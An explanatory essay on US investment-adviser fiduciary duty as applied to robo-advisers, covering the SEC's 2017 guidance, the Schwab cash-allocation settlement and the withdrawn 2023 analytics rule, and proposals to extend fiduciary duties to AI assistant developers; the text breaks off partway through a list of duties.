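# Fiduciary duty for robo-advisers as a template for AI advisers

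## How the SEC applied adviser duties to robo-advisers in 2017

A robo-adviser is an investment adviser that manages clients' money online by algorithm, with little or no human contact. In February 2017 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, told these firms that they owe clients the same fiduciary duty as any other registered adviser, and suggested ways to meet it. The staff was applying a duty that dates from 1940 to businesses whose clients might never speak to a person, and created no new law. Scholars and legislators now propose similar duties for the companies behind general-purpose AI systems.

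### The duty under the Advisers Act

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, has discretion over another person's affairs and must by law use it in that person's interest. Unlike a shopkeeper, a fiduciary may not push whichever product earns the best margin, even if the sales talk is honest.

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 (the Advisers Act) made investment advisers fiduciaries but did not define their duty. Section 206, codified as *Prohibited transactions by investment advisers* (2023), bars advisers from defrauding clients and from any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on them. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted those words broadly in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The adviser in that case bought shares for its own account, recommended them to clients as long-term investments, then sold its own holding at a profit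 when the price rose. The Court held that the SEC could obtain an injunction forcing the adviser to disclose the practice without proving that the adviser meant to injure clients or that any client lost money.

The ruling rested on the view that Congress had wanted to eliminate, or at least expose, every conflict of interest that might incline an adviser "consciously or unconsciously" toward advice that was not disinterested. A conflict of interest here means any interest of the adviser's that could pull its advice away from what is best for the client. The word "unconsciously" later helped in applying this standard to software, which has no motives to prove.

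The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is the fullest official account of the duty. It came two years after the robo-adviser guidance, but the Commission presented it as a restatement of existing law and, in a footnote, applied it to robo-advisers by name. It divides the fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

Under the duty of care, an adviser must give competent, informed advice in the client's best interest. For a retail client, that means asking about finances, investment experience, financial sophistication and goals, and investigating an investment before recommending it. The adviser may choose a more expensive product if it has a reason based on the client's objectives. If it chooses the brokers who carry out trades, it must seek the best overall terms. It must also monitor the account as often as the relationship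 requires. A firm that charges a continuing fee to manage a portfolio has a fairly extensive duty to monitor, while one that sells a single financial plan for a one-time fee probably has none.

The duty of loyalty bars an adviser from putting its own interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent.

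### When disclosure is enough, and what a client can waive

Much of the practical argument concerns whether to eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it. A firm may keep a conflict if it describes it specifically enough for the client to accept or reject it. The SEC considers it inadequate to disclose only that the firm has "conflicts", or that it "may" have a conflict when it already has one. How specific the disclosure must be depends on the client, since a pension fund can analyze a complicated arrangement that would baffle a first-time saver.

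An adviser's disclosure of a conflict of interest must put the client in a position to understand it, but the adviser does not have to prove that a particular client understood. The client can then consent implicitly, by signing up or staying with the adviser. The adviser cannot rely on that consent if it knew, or should have known, that the client did not understand the conflict. Some conflicts are too complex or extensive to explain to retail clients in specific and understandable terms. The adviser must then eliminate the conflict, or change its practices until a client can understand and consent to what remains.

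In the Commission's view, disclosure and consent stop a conflict of interest from being a breach in itself, but the adviser must still give advice in the client's best interest. For example, if a client agrees that the firm may earn money from certain funds, the firm still may not recommend a bad portfolio.

An adviser and client may agree to limit the adviser's role, for example to managing a bond portfolio within set limits, but the client cannot waive the fiduciary duty. However sophisticated the client, a contract may not state that the adviser is not a fiduciary, waive all conflicts in advance, or waive a specific obligation under the Advisers Act. The Commission also saw few if any circumstances in which an adviser could properly ask a retail client to release it from liability for claims that the law does not let the client waive. A robo-adviser therefore cannot disclaim the duty in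 its terms of service.

SEC enforcement has lately focused more on disclosure than on care. In March 2026, the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* found that Ally Invest had breached its fiduciary duty by failing to disclose material facts about the cash allocation in its robo-adviser accounts. The law firm Stradley observed in *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* that all but one of the SEC's fiduciary actions under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, rested on the 1963 case's duty to disclose conflicts rather than on the broader 2019 account, which includes care.

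### How a robo-adviser works

A new client fills in a questionnaire on a website or app. Some firms ask only for age, income and financial goals, while others also ask about living expenses, how long the client plans to invest and how much risk they can tolerate. An algorithm uses the answers to recommend a portfolio, often made up of exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on an exchange). At some firms, it chooses from several portfolios the firm has set up in advance. Once the client accepts, the firm has discretion over the account. Its algorithm invests the money and periodically rebalances the portfolio, buying and selling to bring the holdings back to their target proportions. Some services also sell investments that have lost value so that the client can claim the losses on their taxes.

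At some robo-advisers, a human adviser discusses the plan with the client and refines it, while at others the client can reach only technical support staff. Leaving out the human adviser's time can make the service cheap. Anderson, Burns and colleagues (2017), in *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers*, put robo-advisers' assets under management in 2015 at $55 billion to $65 billion and cited a projection of about $500 billion by 2020.

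### The 2017 guidance and its legal weight

The SEC's Division of Investment Management published its guidance for robo-advisers on February 23, 2017, as IM Guidance Update 2017-02. The full text is in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection of documents on digital advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis. The staff covered disclosure, suitability and compliance, and presented almost all of the guidance as things a firm "may wish to consider". They stated at the end that the document was not a rule or regulation and that the Commission had neither approved nor disapproved it.

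The underlying duty, by contrast, was binding. In the press release that accompanied the guidance, the SEC (2017) explained that robo-advisers are registered investment advisers, which have fiduciary obligations. The duty falls on the firm, so nobody had to decide whether an algorithm can be loyal. The staff used "robo-adviser" for both the firm and its automated program, but only the firm can register with the SEC, adopt a compliance policy or pay a penalty.

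### Disclosure

With a human adviser, a puzzled client can ask. With a robo-adviser, the client may have nothing to go on except what appears on a screen, so the staff put a good deal of weight on what the firm puts there. It suggested that firms consider explaining:

- that an algorithm manages the account, and which jobs it does, such as recommending the portfolio or rebalancing it;
- the algorithm's assumptions and limitations, including those of any financial theory behind it;
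- its particular risks, for example that it might rebalance without regard to market conditions, or fail to address a prolonged change in them;
- when the firm would override it, perhaps by halting trading in a stressed market;
- how closely people supervise, since staff may oversee the algorithm without watching each client's account;
- any third party's part in developing, managing or owning the algorithm, and the conflicts that this creates.

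The staff also wanted clients to know about direct and indirect costs, how the firm uses their answers, and when to update those answers. It warned firms against implying that they offer more than they do, such as by presenting a service that ignores a client's debts and taxes as a comprehensive financial plan. The staff suggested putting key facts before the sign-up process, using pop-up boxes for emphasis, and adapting the text to phones. It reminded firms that a court may treat a disclosure as misleading if the important part is in a footnote or appendix.

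The SEC staff's example of a third-party conflict shows how the duty applies when the bias is in the code. A supplier offers its algorithm to a robo-adviser at a discount, and the algorithm directs clients into products from which the supplier earns a fee. The supplier recovers the discount through these fees, and clients bear the cost without knowing about the arrangement.

Suppose two funds track the same market, one charging 0.05 percent a year and the other 0.25 percent, and the algorithm's supplier collects a fee from the second. If the algorithm picks the second fund, a client with $50,000 pays an extra $100 a year. The advisory firm has a conflict of interest even if nobody there chose that result or knows about it, because the discount it gets on the algorithm gives it a reason to keep using one that favors the supplier.

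Under the Commission's 2019 standard, the firm would have to tell clients that the discount exists and how it could affect their portfolios, in terms they could act on. If it could not explain the arrangement clearly enough, it would have to end or mitigate the conflict, for example by paying full price for software with no such preference. If the two funds were alike in everything but cost, disclosure would not justify the recommendation, because the firm would have no reason based on the client's objectives for choosing the more expensive one. The adviser that has the client bears all of these obligations, even if another company wrote the code.

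### Suitability

An adviser must reasonably determine that its advice suits the client's financial situation and objectives. SEC staff had noticed that many robo-advisers relied mainly or wholly on an online questionnaire to do this, often with no way for clients to add context and no one to ask them follow-up questions. The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions gather enough information to support the advice and are clear enough for clients to understand. They set no minimum number of questions, which the law firm Morgan Lewis noted with approval.

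A client might give a robo-adviser inconsistent answers, such as asking for a conservative strategy but also wanting to hold mostly high-yield bonds, which carry a high risk of default. An elderly client might report a very long investment horizon. A human adviser would probably ask about such answers. The SEC staff suggested that robo-advisers build in a similar check, either an alert that invites the client to reconsider or an automatic flag that sends the answers to the firm for review.

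Some services also let clients overrule the recommendation by moving a slider to a more aggressive portfolio than the one the algorithm proposed. The staff suggested that firms explain why another portfolio may fit the client's stated goals better, and perhaps warn of the mismatch in a pop-up box. It did not ask firms to forbid clients from overruling the recommendation.

### Compliance

SEC rules already required every registered adviser to adopt written compliance policies, review them each year and appoint a chief compliance officer. The SEC's staff suggested that robo-advisers extend those policies to their code. A firm would test its algorithm before launch and periodically afterward, check that it performs as the firm has described, and make sure modifications do not harm client accounts. The firm would also tell clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios and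 oversee any outside company that develops, owns or manages the software.

The SEC had already treated a coding error as a fiduciary matter. The staff cited a settled 2011 case against two affiliated advisers in the AXA Rosenberg group, which used a quantitative model to manage client money. The SEC found that they had breached their duty by concealing a material error in the model and delaying its repair. The breach was in how the firms responded to the error, so the case did not make advisers strictly liable for every bug. Morgan Lewis (2017) argued, in response to the staff's suggestion on code changes, that firms constantly make routine changes with no material effect on accounts, and that a duty to announce them all would discourage improvement.

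### Objections from the industry's lawyers

The law firm Dechert, in *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on “Robo-Advisers”* (2017), called the guidance serious and balanced but criticized the staff for discussing algorithms at length without defining "algorithm". Dechert also objected that the staff had not explained which features of automated advice raise compliance problems that human advice does not, although much investment advice mixes the two. Morgan Lewis went further, arguing that traditional advisers have long relied on technology too, and that one could equally ask whether an adviser should disclose that it doesn't use any.

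The missing definition caused few problems in 2017 because the fiduciary duty already applied to every registered adviser, whether or not its tools counted as algorithms. The same gap would be a serious problem in a statute that imposed duties on anyone who offers a certain kind of software.

Dechert also worried that automated advice might attract closer scrutiny, and perhaps a higher standard of liability, simply because it leaves an audit trail and human judgment does not. Automated advice is indeed easier to examine, since an examiner can rerun a questionnaire repeatedly and compare the portfolios, but can't test a human adviser's judgment that way. Still, the same records would let a firm show that it had followed its stated method, and a client with a grievance is surely better off having them. Dechert's practical objection is stronger. A firm that licenses its algorithm may be unable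 to give clients more than a general description of it, because the supplier wants to protect its proprietary code.

Although the suggestions were nominally optional, the law firm Morgan Lewis expected SEC examiners to build them into their inspections of robo-advisers. It advised firms to record which suggestions they had adopted and why the others did not apply.

Robo-advisers were already subject to the Advisers Act when the SEC staff wrote its 2017 guidance, because they had registered under it. The newer proposals concern products whose makers may never have registered as advisers of any kind. An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational AI system that people use for advice and other help. An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also carries out tasks for a user, such as buying or booking.

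## The Schwab case and the limits of disclosure

In June 2022, three subsidiaries of the brokerage Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges over their robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. The service charged no advisory fee, and Schwab instead made its money from cash it required clients to keep in their portfolios. The SEC found that Schwab had misled clients about why it required the cash. Because this conflict of interest was simple to describe, the case is a useful test of how well disclosure can protect clients.

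### How a free robo-adviser made money

Most other robo-advisers charged an advisory fee, but Schwab instead held a fixed share of every portfolio in cash, from 6 percent in the most aggressive to 29.4 percent in the most conservative. It moved the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out at a higher rate than it paid the clients and kept the difference. The SEC alleged that managers had set the average cash share at 12.5 percent so that Schwab could do without a fee, according to *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients*, by Cleary Gottlieb lawyers Bergen, Bednar and Shamailova (2022).

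Suppose a client has $50,000 in Schwab's service, with 10 percent, or $5,000, in cash, and Schwab's bank earns 2.5 percentage points more on its loans than it pays the client. The bank keeps $125 a year, as much as an advisory fee of 0.25 percent on the whole account. At the same balance and margin, it would keep $75 from the boldest clients, who hold 6 percent in cash, and $367.50, nearly five times as much, from the most cautious, who hold 29.4 percent.

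The client's loss is a separate amount that depends on the market. If the client's other investments return 6 percentage points more than cash over a year, keeping $5,000 in cash costs the client $300. If those investments fall, holding cash reduces the portfolio's loss.

### What Schwab told its clients

From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" set the cash share and that the service would seek "optimal return[s]". Yet the SEC found in *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) that Schwab's own data showed the cash would earn clients less money for the same risk under most market conditions. According to the SEC, Schwab set the cash share first and only then applied its methodology to build the rest of the portfolio around it. Schwab also advertised the service as having no hidden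 fees, and told clients that the bank's earnings created a "potential" conflict of interest when the conflict already existed.

Schwab had written a better disclosure before the launch. One subsidiary's brochure explained that the cash share was higher than at other services because clients paid no fee, that this was a conflict of interest, and that the extra cash could hurt performance in a rising market. Bergen and colleagues report that the subsidiary removed details of the conflict after critics attacked the service in the press in late February 2015. The earlier brochure makes it hard to argue that the arrangement was too complicated to explain.

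The payment consisted of about $46 million in profits, more than $5 million in interest and a $135 million penalty, all of which was to go to affected clients. Schwab settled without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its disclosures, advertising and marketing.

Charles Schwab's public reply, *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures*, described the matter as historical and defended the product. The company said it was "proud" to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some cash, that it did not hide that it earned revenue from its services, and that it considered cash a key part of any sound investment strategy.

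### Would honest disclosure have made the cash lawful?

Bergen and colleagues point out that the SEC did not allege that the cash allocations themselves were wrongful. The settlement fits that reading, because Schwab had to change how it described the service but could keep running it the same way. Schwab still told clients, in a notice at the foot of its 2022 statement, that it earned income from their cash. It also said that the cash lowered performance "under certain market conditions", which is milder than the SEC's "most" market conditions.

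Under the standard the Commission set out in 2019, Schwab would have answered the charge of disloyalty if it had made full disclosure and obtained informed consent. For the illustrative account, it could have written a short notice stating that it keeps 10 percent in cash so that its bank can earn about $125 a year, and that in most markets the client would do better with less cash. A first-time saver could understand that and compare it with a rival's fee.

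Consent would not have settled whether the portfolio was in the client's best interest. Schwab could hardly defend holding so much cash as protection against risk when its own data showed clients earning less for the same risk. It has a better defense on price, because the SEC alleged that the cash lowered returns by about as much as an advisory fee would have. A well-informed client might reasonably have preferred holding the cash to paying a fee. This defense is weaker for someone with 29.4 percent in cash, although a cautious investor would want some cash anyway and gives up less by not holding shares.

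The same allocation would probably have been lawful with honest disclosure, at least where its cost stayed close to an ordinary fee. This conclusion is a reading of the 2019 standard, since no court ruled on the question.

The case is also weak evidence about bias hidden in code, because managers chose the cash share and the software applied it. An examiner could have found the percentage by filling in the questionnaire, but would have needed Schwab's internal analyses to show that the company knew what the cash was likely to cost clients.

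### The clients' lawsuit

Schwab's clients had already sued over the conflict itself. In September 2021, Lauren Barbiero and two other clients filed *Barbiero et al v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2021), a proposed class action that accused the firm of self-dealing, breaching its fiduciary duty and violating California's unfair competition law. They estimated that the cash had cost investors as much as $500 million in market gains, according to InvestmentNews' *Judge tosses class-action complaint against Schwab robo-adviser* (2022).

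Schwab argued that its clients had consented, because they had approved their portfolios, including the cash, before investing, and because it had clearly told them that its affiliated bank would earn revenue from the deposits (ThinkAdvisor, *Schwab Asks Court to Dismiss Class-Action Suit Over Cash Sweeps*, 2021). The SEC's findings make that defense look weak, because clients who knew that the bank made money still did not know that its revenue had determined how much cash they held.

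On June 7, 2022, six days before the SEC announced its settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed the suit without deciding the question. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the clients could not file the suit again. The judge relied on the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars many state-law class actions that allege deception in connection with trading in nationally listed securities.

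The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Lauren Barbiero v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2023). The judges accepted that the clients did not have to prove misrepresentation for every claim, but held that deception was still central to the case. They also rejected the argument that the dispute concerned only cash, because complaining that Schwab held too much cash amounts to complaining that it should have traded securities differently. Amending the complaint could not fix the problem. The clients' claim of disloyalty failed because the court treated it as a claim of deception, even though the SEC had recovered money for clients by charging deception.

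### How typical Schwab was

Other robo-advisers had also made false statements to clients, though on a smaller scale. In December 2018, the SEC brought its first two enforcement actions against robo-advisers (SEC, 2018). Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion, had promised to watch client accounts for wash sales but did not. In a wash sale, an investor sells at a loss and soon buys back much the same investment, which can undo the tax benefit. Over more than three years, wash sales occurred in at least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in Wealthfront's tax-loss strategy. Hedgeable, a much smaller firm, had compared its performance with that of two competitors but included less than 4 percent of its own accounts, a group with above-average returns. Wealthfront paid a penalty of $250,000 and Hedgeable paid $80,000, also without admitting or denying the findings.

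In November 2021, SEC staff published the results of their examinations of robo-advisers. They had sent nearly every firm a deficiency letter, which lists problems for the firm to correct, and most often criticized compliance programs, including their policies and testing. Many firms had no policies for assessing whether their algorithms performed as intended, according to *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*, a summary by the compliance vendor CSS. The staff had suggested such checks four years earlier.

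Schwab was therefore not the only firm to make inaccurate disclosures. The case stood out for its size and because the misleading statements hid how the company made money.

### The 2023 proposal to remove conflicts

In July 2023, the SEC proposed to stop relying on disclosure for a large class of conflicts. Its proposed rules, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), would have applied to investment advisers and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers) whenever their dealings with investors involved technology that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes".

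A firm would have had to work through three steps:

1. Examine and test the technology to find out whether it takes the firm's interests into account, to any degree.
2. Determine whether that puts the firm's interests ahead of investors'.
3. If it does, eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect.

For example, an adviser might use a model that estimates both a client's return on an investment and the performance fee the adviser would earn. Under the proposal, the adviser could have kept the model if the client did at least as well as they would have without the fee estimate, but would still have had to disclose the conflict. If the model rejected investments with acceptable returns because the fee was too small, the adviser would have had to correct this, for instance by removing the fee from the calculation or by giving extra weight to factors that favor the client until the bias disappeared.

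The SEC suggested measuring the bias by comparing a system's results with and without the factor in question. Firms would have had to test before launch, before any material change and periodically after that, partly because a learning system can drift toward favoring the firm without anyone intending it. They would also have had to keep written policies and review them every year.

The SEC argued that disclosure might not work for such technology. An accurate description of a system that draws on huge datasets and adapts to each investor could be long, highly technical and constantly changing, so investors would struggle to understand it. The harm could also spread quickly, since one biased model might send the same advice through a chatbot, phone notifications and a robo-adviser. The bias could be accidental. If a firm's data included current, lower costs for its own funds but outdated,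 higher costs for identical funds from competitors, the algorithm would favor the firm's funds.

The SEC cited Schwab as an example of harm to investors, while conceding that the action had focused on disclosure. Schwab is an awkward example because its conflict could be described in a few sentences and the company had once disclosed it. The argument that disclosure is not enough is much stronger for a system with a bias that emerges from training and that its operator cannot readily describe.

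The proposal might not even have clearly covered Schwab's arrangement. The SEC wrote that firms would have to analyze conflicts like Schwab's, but its draft counted only the interests of the firm and of individuals associated with it. It left out affiliated companies, such as the bank that profited from Schwab clients' cash. The SEC cited Schwab when it asked the public whether to extend the rules to affiliates.

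### Objections and withdrawal

The commissioners approved the proposal by three votes to two, along party lines, according to ICI, the fund industry's trade group. Mark Uyeda, then an SEC commissioner, voted against it and called its definition of technology "breathtakingly broad" in *Statement on the Proposals re* (Uyeda, 2023). The SEC had confirmed that a spreadsheet for recommending a mix of assets could qualify, and Uyeda thought a desktop calculator or even an abacus might too. Firms would have had to document why such harmless tools posed no conflict, and some might have avoided useful automation to escape the paperwork.

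Uyeda also considered the rules unnecessary, because the SEC had strengthened its standards for both advisers and brokers in 2019. He argued that if some dealings between brokers and investors fell outside those standards, the SEC should have written a narrower rule for them. The online broker Robinhood had similarly argued in a 2021 letter to the SEC that investors can navigate conflicts when firms disclose them adequately.

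Some of the industry's opposition concerned brokers more than robo-advisers. Critics warned that the rules would drive firms from brokerage toward advisory accounts and leave small investors without advice, as InsuranceNewsNet reported in *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry*.

The objection that the rules are too broad is persuasive. A firm can check a spreadsheet by reading its formulas, and reviewing a calculator every year achieves little. But this doesn't show that disclosure is enough for a system that nobody can explain to a client. A narrower rule could have covered only technology whose effects a firm cannot describe specifically enough for informed consent, and required only honest disclosure for a simple arrangement like Schwab's. Legislators who want to ban self-dealing by AI agents face the same choice between a broad rule and a narrow one.

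The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with thirteen others. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC stated that it did not intend to issue final rules and would start with a new proposal if it returned to the subject. It did not say in the notice whether disclosure works for complex algorithms.

The withdrawal of the proposal left the older fiduciary duty in place. The SEC had noted in 2023 that when a client cannot give informed consent to a conflict of interest, an adviser might meet that duty by the methods the proposal described. But the withdrawal dropped the proposed requirement to test for such conflicts, and without that requirement a firm may never learn that it has one.

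## Do AI companies already owe users a fiduciary duty?

Schwab's subsidiaries owed clients a fiduciary duty because they were investment advisers under the Advisers Act. If an AI assistant gives investment advice, the company behind it might owe users a fiduciary duty for the same reason. It might also owe one at common law, the law that judges develop case by case, because courts can find a fiduciary relationship based on how two parties have dealt with each other. The Advisers Act has a fairly definite test but covers only advice about securities. Common law could also cover medical, legal or shopping advice, but scholars disagree about whether it extends to AI.

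### The Advisers Act's definition of an adviser

Section 202(a)(11) of the Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as a person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. A "person" can be a company. Section 206, the source of the fiduciary duty, applies to anyone who meets this definition, so an AI company that met it would owe the duty even if it had not registered.

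Suppose a 58-year-old pays $20 a month for an AI assistant. She tells it that she has $50,000 in savings, a mortgage and nine years until retirement, and asks how to invest the money. The assistant recommends putting 60 percent in a specific stock fund and 40 percent in a specific bond fund. Shares in a fund are securities, so the advice meets that part of the legal definition of an investment adviser. It is less clear that the company gives the advice for compensation or is in the business of giving it.

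In a 1987 release, SEC staff read "compensation" as any economic benefit, even if the client pays no separate charge for advice. The subscription and a commission from the fund's manager would probably both count. A free assistant that runs general advertising is a harder case. Under the same release, a firm is in the business of advising if it presents itself as an adviser, charges specifically for advice, or recommends specific securities more than rarely. An assistant with millions of users may well recommend specific funds every day, though the company behind it could reply that it sells a general-purpose tool that people happen to ask about money. The Act excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose investment advice is solely incidental to their profession, but it has no matching exclusion for software companies.

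### Lowe and the exclusion for publishers

The company's best defense is probably the Act's exclusion for genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation", which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had kept publishing investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his firm's registration over his criminal convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's money. The newsletters recommended particular stocks, but every subscriber received the same text. The Court ruled for Lowe, reading the Act as aimed at personal advice. It held that the exclusion protected the newsletters as long as his dealings with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal". A protected publication also had to offer disinterested commentary and appear regularly, which ruled out a tipster's occasional bulletins.

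The assistant's answer to the 58-year-old looks quite different from Lowe's newsletter, because it depends on her age, debts and plans, and nobody else receives it. The company could argue that the same model answers everyone, or that *Lowe* was about relationships between people. The SEC's treatment of robo-advisers weakens both arguments, since those firms also run one algorithm for all their clients, many of whom never deal with a human. An assistant that explains index funds in much the same words to anyone who asks is closer to the newsletter.

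Three justices would have decided *Lowe* on free-speech grounds instead. Justice White, writing for them, distinguished speech to the public from the work of a professional who handles a client's affairs and exercises judgment based on that client's needs. An AI company would surely raise the First Amendment too, but on White's reasoning its personal recommendations would get less protection than its general explanations.

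A paid assistant that recommends named securities to fit a user's circumstances therefore meets the definition fairly well, and an AI agent with authority to trade for the user meets it better. This is an inference from a case about printed newsletters. It would also put AI companies in an awkward position, because the same product can give general information in one conversation and act as an adviser in the next. A disclaimer that the assistant does not give financial advice might help show that the company does not present itself as an adviser, but it would not change what the assistant recommends.

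### What regulators said in 2026

Brian Daly directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, whose staff wrote the 2017 guidance. In a speech to the Investment Company Institute on February 3, 2026, he imagined a fund offering investors an AI agent trained on its offering documents, which could explain fees or conflicts of interest in plain English. He asked whether the agent would count as marketing, whether it would "require registration as an investment adviser", and how to supervise it (Tunstall, 2026, *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue*). He called these questions solvable but did not answer them. The registration question is unlikely to be settled for an assistant that chooses among thousands of funds if it is still open for a tool that explains one fund's documents.

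Daly announced no new rules. He invited firms to propose pilot programs or to ask for staff guidance or no-action relief (Mutual Fund Directors Forum, *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI*, 2026). No-action relief is an assurance that the staff will not recommend enforcement. In January he had told advisers that they could use AI to help decide how to vote clients' shares, but should not let systems that carry out their own recommendations replace human judgment (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). By October he was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

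That message makes sense for registered advisers, who already know they owe the duty. It leaves open whether the maker of a general-purpose assistant is an adviser at all. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have pressed the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, for the agency's view of investment advice delivered through AI agents, and have raised the question of AI developers' accountability.

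Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined the question more directly in *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, a review led by its executive director Sheldon Mills and published on July 6, 2026. British law draws a boundary much like the one in *Lowe*. A firm needs authorization to recommend investments based on someone's circumstances, but generally not to provide information. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) warned that general-purpose assistants may give highly personalized recommendations from outside the FCA's remit, while authorized firms complain that the rules stop them from offering similar help. Referral fees and paid placement could also become established in these assistants before regulators catch up. Mills recommended that the FCA finish reviewing the boundary within three to six months, and thought it could clarify the position through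 guidance, without legislation. None of the review's seven priority recommendations calls for a fiduciary duty. An AI company brought within the FCA's remit would instead face existing rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

### From information fiduciaries to "risky agents"

The common-law argument began with online platforms. In the mid-2010s the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating companies such as Facebook and Google as information fiduciaries, which would owe users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality because they hold users' data. Balkin compared them to doctors and lawyers, who must not use what they learn about patients and clients to harm them. Platforms also know a great deal about their users, who cannot see what happens to the information and have little choice but to trust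 the company. Balkin proposed fewer obligations for platforms than doctors have. Platforms could still make money from users' data, as long as they did not betray the trust they had invited.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2019. They argued that a company's directors already owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders, so a duty to users would give them conflicting obligations. They also argued that the business model itself creates a conflict of interest, because companies that sell targeted advertising make more money when users spend more time on the service and reveal more about themselves. Finally, they feared that the fiduciary label would make platforms look more trustworthy than they are and distract lawmakers from stronger remedies, such as breaking them up.

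The shareholder objection is the weaker one. Directors have no duty to make money by breaking the law, so a legal duty to users would limit them just as safety or tax law does. In *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King point out that companies in healthcare and finance already owe duties to patients or clients alongside their duties to shareholders. Schwab is one of them, but its case also supports Khan and Pozen's other objection, because the service made money through its conflict of interest. How far that objection applies to an AI assistant depends on who pays for it. A subscription gives the company less reason to steer a user's purchases than advertising or commissions do, though it still has a reason to keep the user subscribed.

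Much of the law depends on what a person intended, but in 2024 Balkin and his Yale colleague Ian Ayres described AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". They proposed judging an AI system's conduct by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and holding the people and companies who design, deploy and use it responsible. An AI system that does a fiduciary's job could be judged by a fiduciary's standard. The Supreme Court's 1963 ruling on investment advisers likewise did not require proof that the adviser meant harm.

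### Marks's test for AI fiduciaries

Ayres and Balkin left open when an AI system is doing a fiduciary's job. William Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), tries to answer that. Marks thinks the information fiduciary proposal failed because platforms lack what fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, real delegation by the user, and vulnerability that comes from trust. Companies now market AI systems as advisors, therapists, agents and companions, and so encourage just this kind of trust. To decide whether a fiduciary duty exists, a court would look at:

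- how the company markets the system;
- how it has designed the system;
- how the system presents itself in conversation;
- how users rely on it in fact.

Suppose two companies build products on the same model. One advertises a "personal money coach" that connects to users' bank accounts, remembers their goals and tells them it is looking out for them. The other offers an assistant that answers occasional questions about bonds and suggests talking to an adviser. Under Marks's test, the first company probably owes its users a fiduciary duty and the second probably does not, even if a few of its users accept every answer without question.

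The most novel part of the test is self-presentation. Marks argues that an AI system can create the duty on its own, through its statements to users and the trust those statements produce. A company could then owe a duty that its marketing never promised, because its model generated promises to always put users first. This would give deployers a good reason to control such statements, but they may struggle to predict when they have become fiduciaries, unlike robo-adviser firms, which know from the day they register.

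The deployer would owe three duties. The duty of loyalty would forbid self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting users' emotional reliance. The duty of care would require competence suited to the system's purpose and capabilities. The duty of confidentiality would require the deployer to get permission before selling or disclosing what users tell it. These duties would cover only what the system had undertaken, so the deployer of a medical chatbot would not take on all of a doctor's obligations. The deployer could not disclaim these duties in its standard terms of service.

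Marks maintains that courts can recognize such a duty now, without legislation, because they have long identified new fiduciary relationships from the facts. They have done so, but they usually look beyond one party's trust and ask whether the other party accepted the role of fiduciary. An AI company would say that it did not. Reliance also varies from user to user, which makes it harder to combine small claims into a class action. The federal statute that ended the Schwab clients' lawsuit could also block similar class actions over AI investment advice.

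Arbitration could be a bigger obstacle, because common law develops only when judges decide cases. Even if a company cannot disclaim its fiduciary duty, its terms may send disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision sets no precedent.

### Lange's argument from an implied undertaking

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) reaches a conclusion like Marks's through an ethical argument. Developers decide how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users cannot inspect those decisions but come to depend on them over months. Lange doesn't think this power alone makes a developer a fiduciary, since employers have similar power over employees. The developer must also make an undertaking, a commitment to act in the user's interest that the user reasonably relies on.

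The developer can give this undertaking without stating it. An assistant built for advice or companionship expresses attention and concern, which invites the user to rely on it. In Lange's view, this can bind the developer even if the contract disclaims the undertaking. That inference is open to doubt, because good salespeople are also attentive and customers know whom they work for. Lange replies that a sale is a single exchange, while an assistant gives continuing support in a relationship the developer designed and can change at will. The undertaking is stronger if the product is meant for sensitive matters, invites users to disclose a lot, or is designed for long use. Even a general-purpose assistant involves such an undertaking once someone has used it for months, customized it and entrusted it with personal information.

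Four duties follow:

- **Loyalty:** the developer must not let its interest in engagement or revenue shape the assistant at the user's expense.
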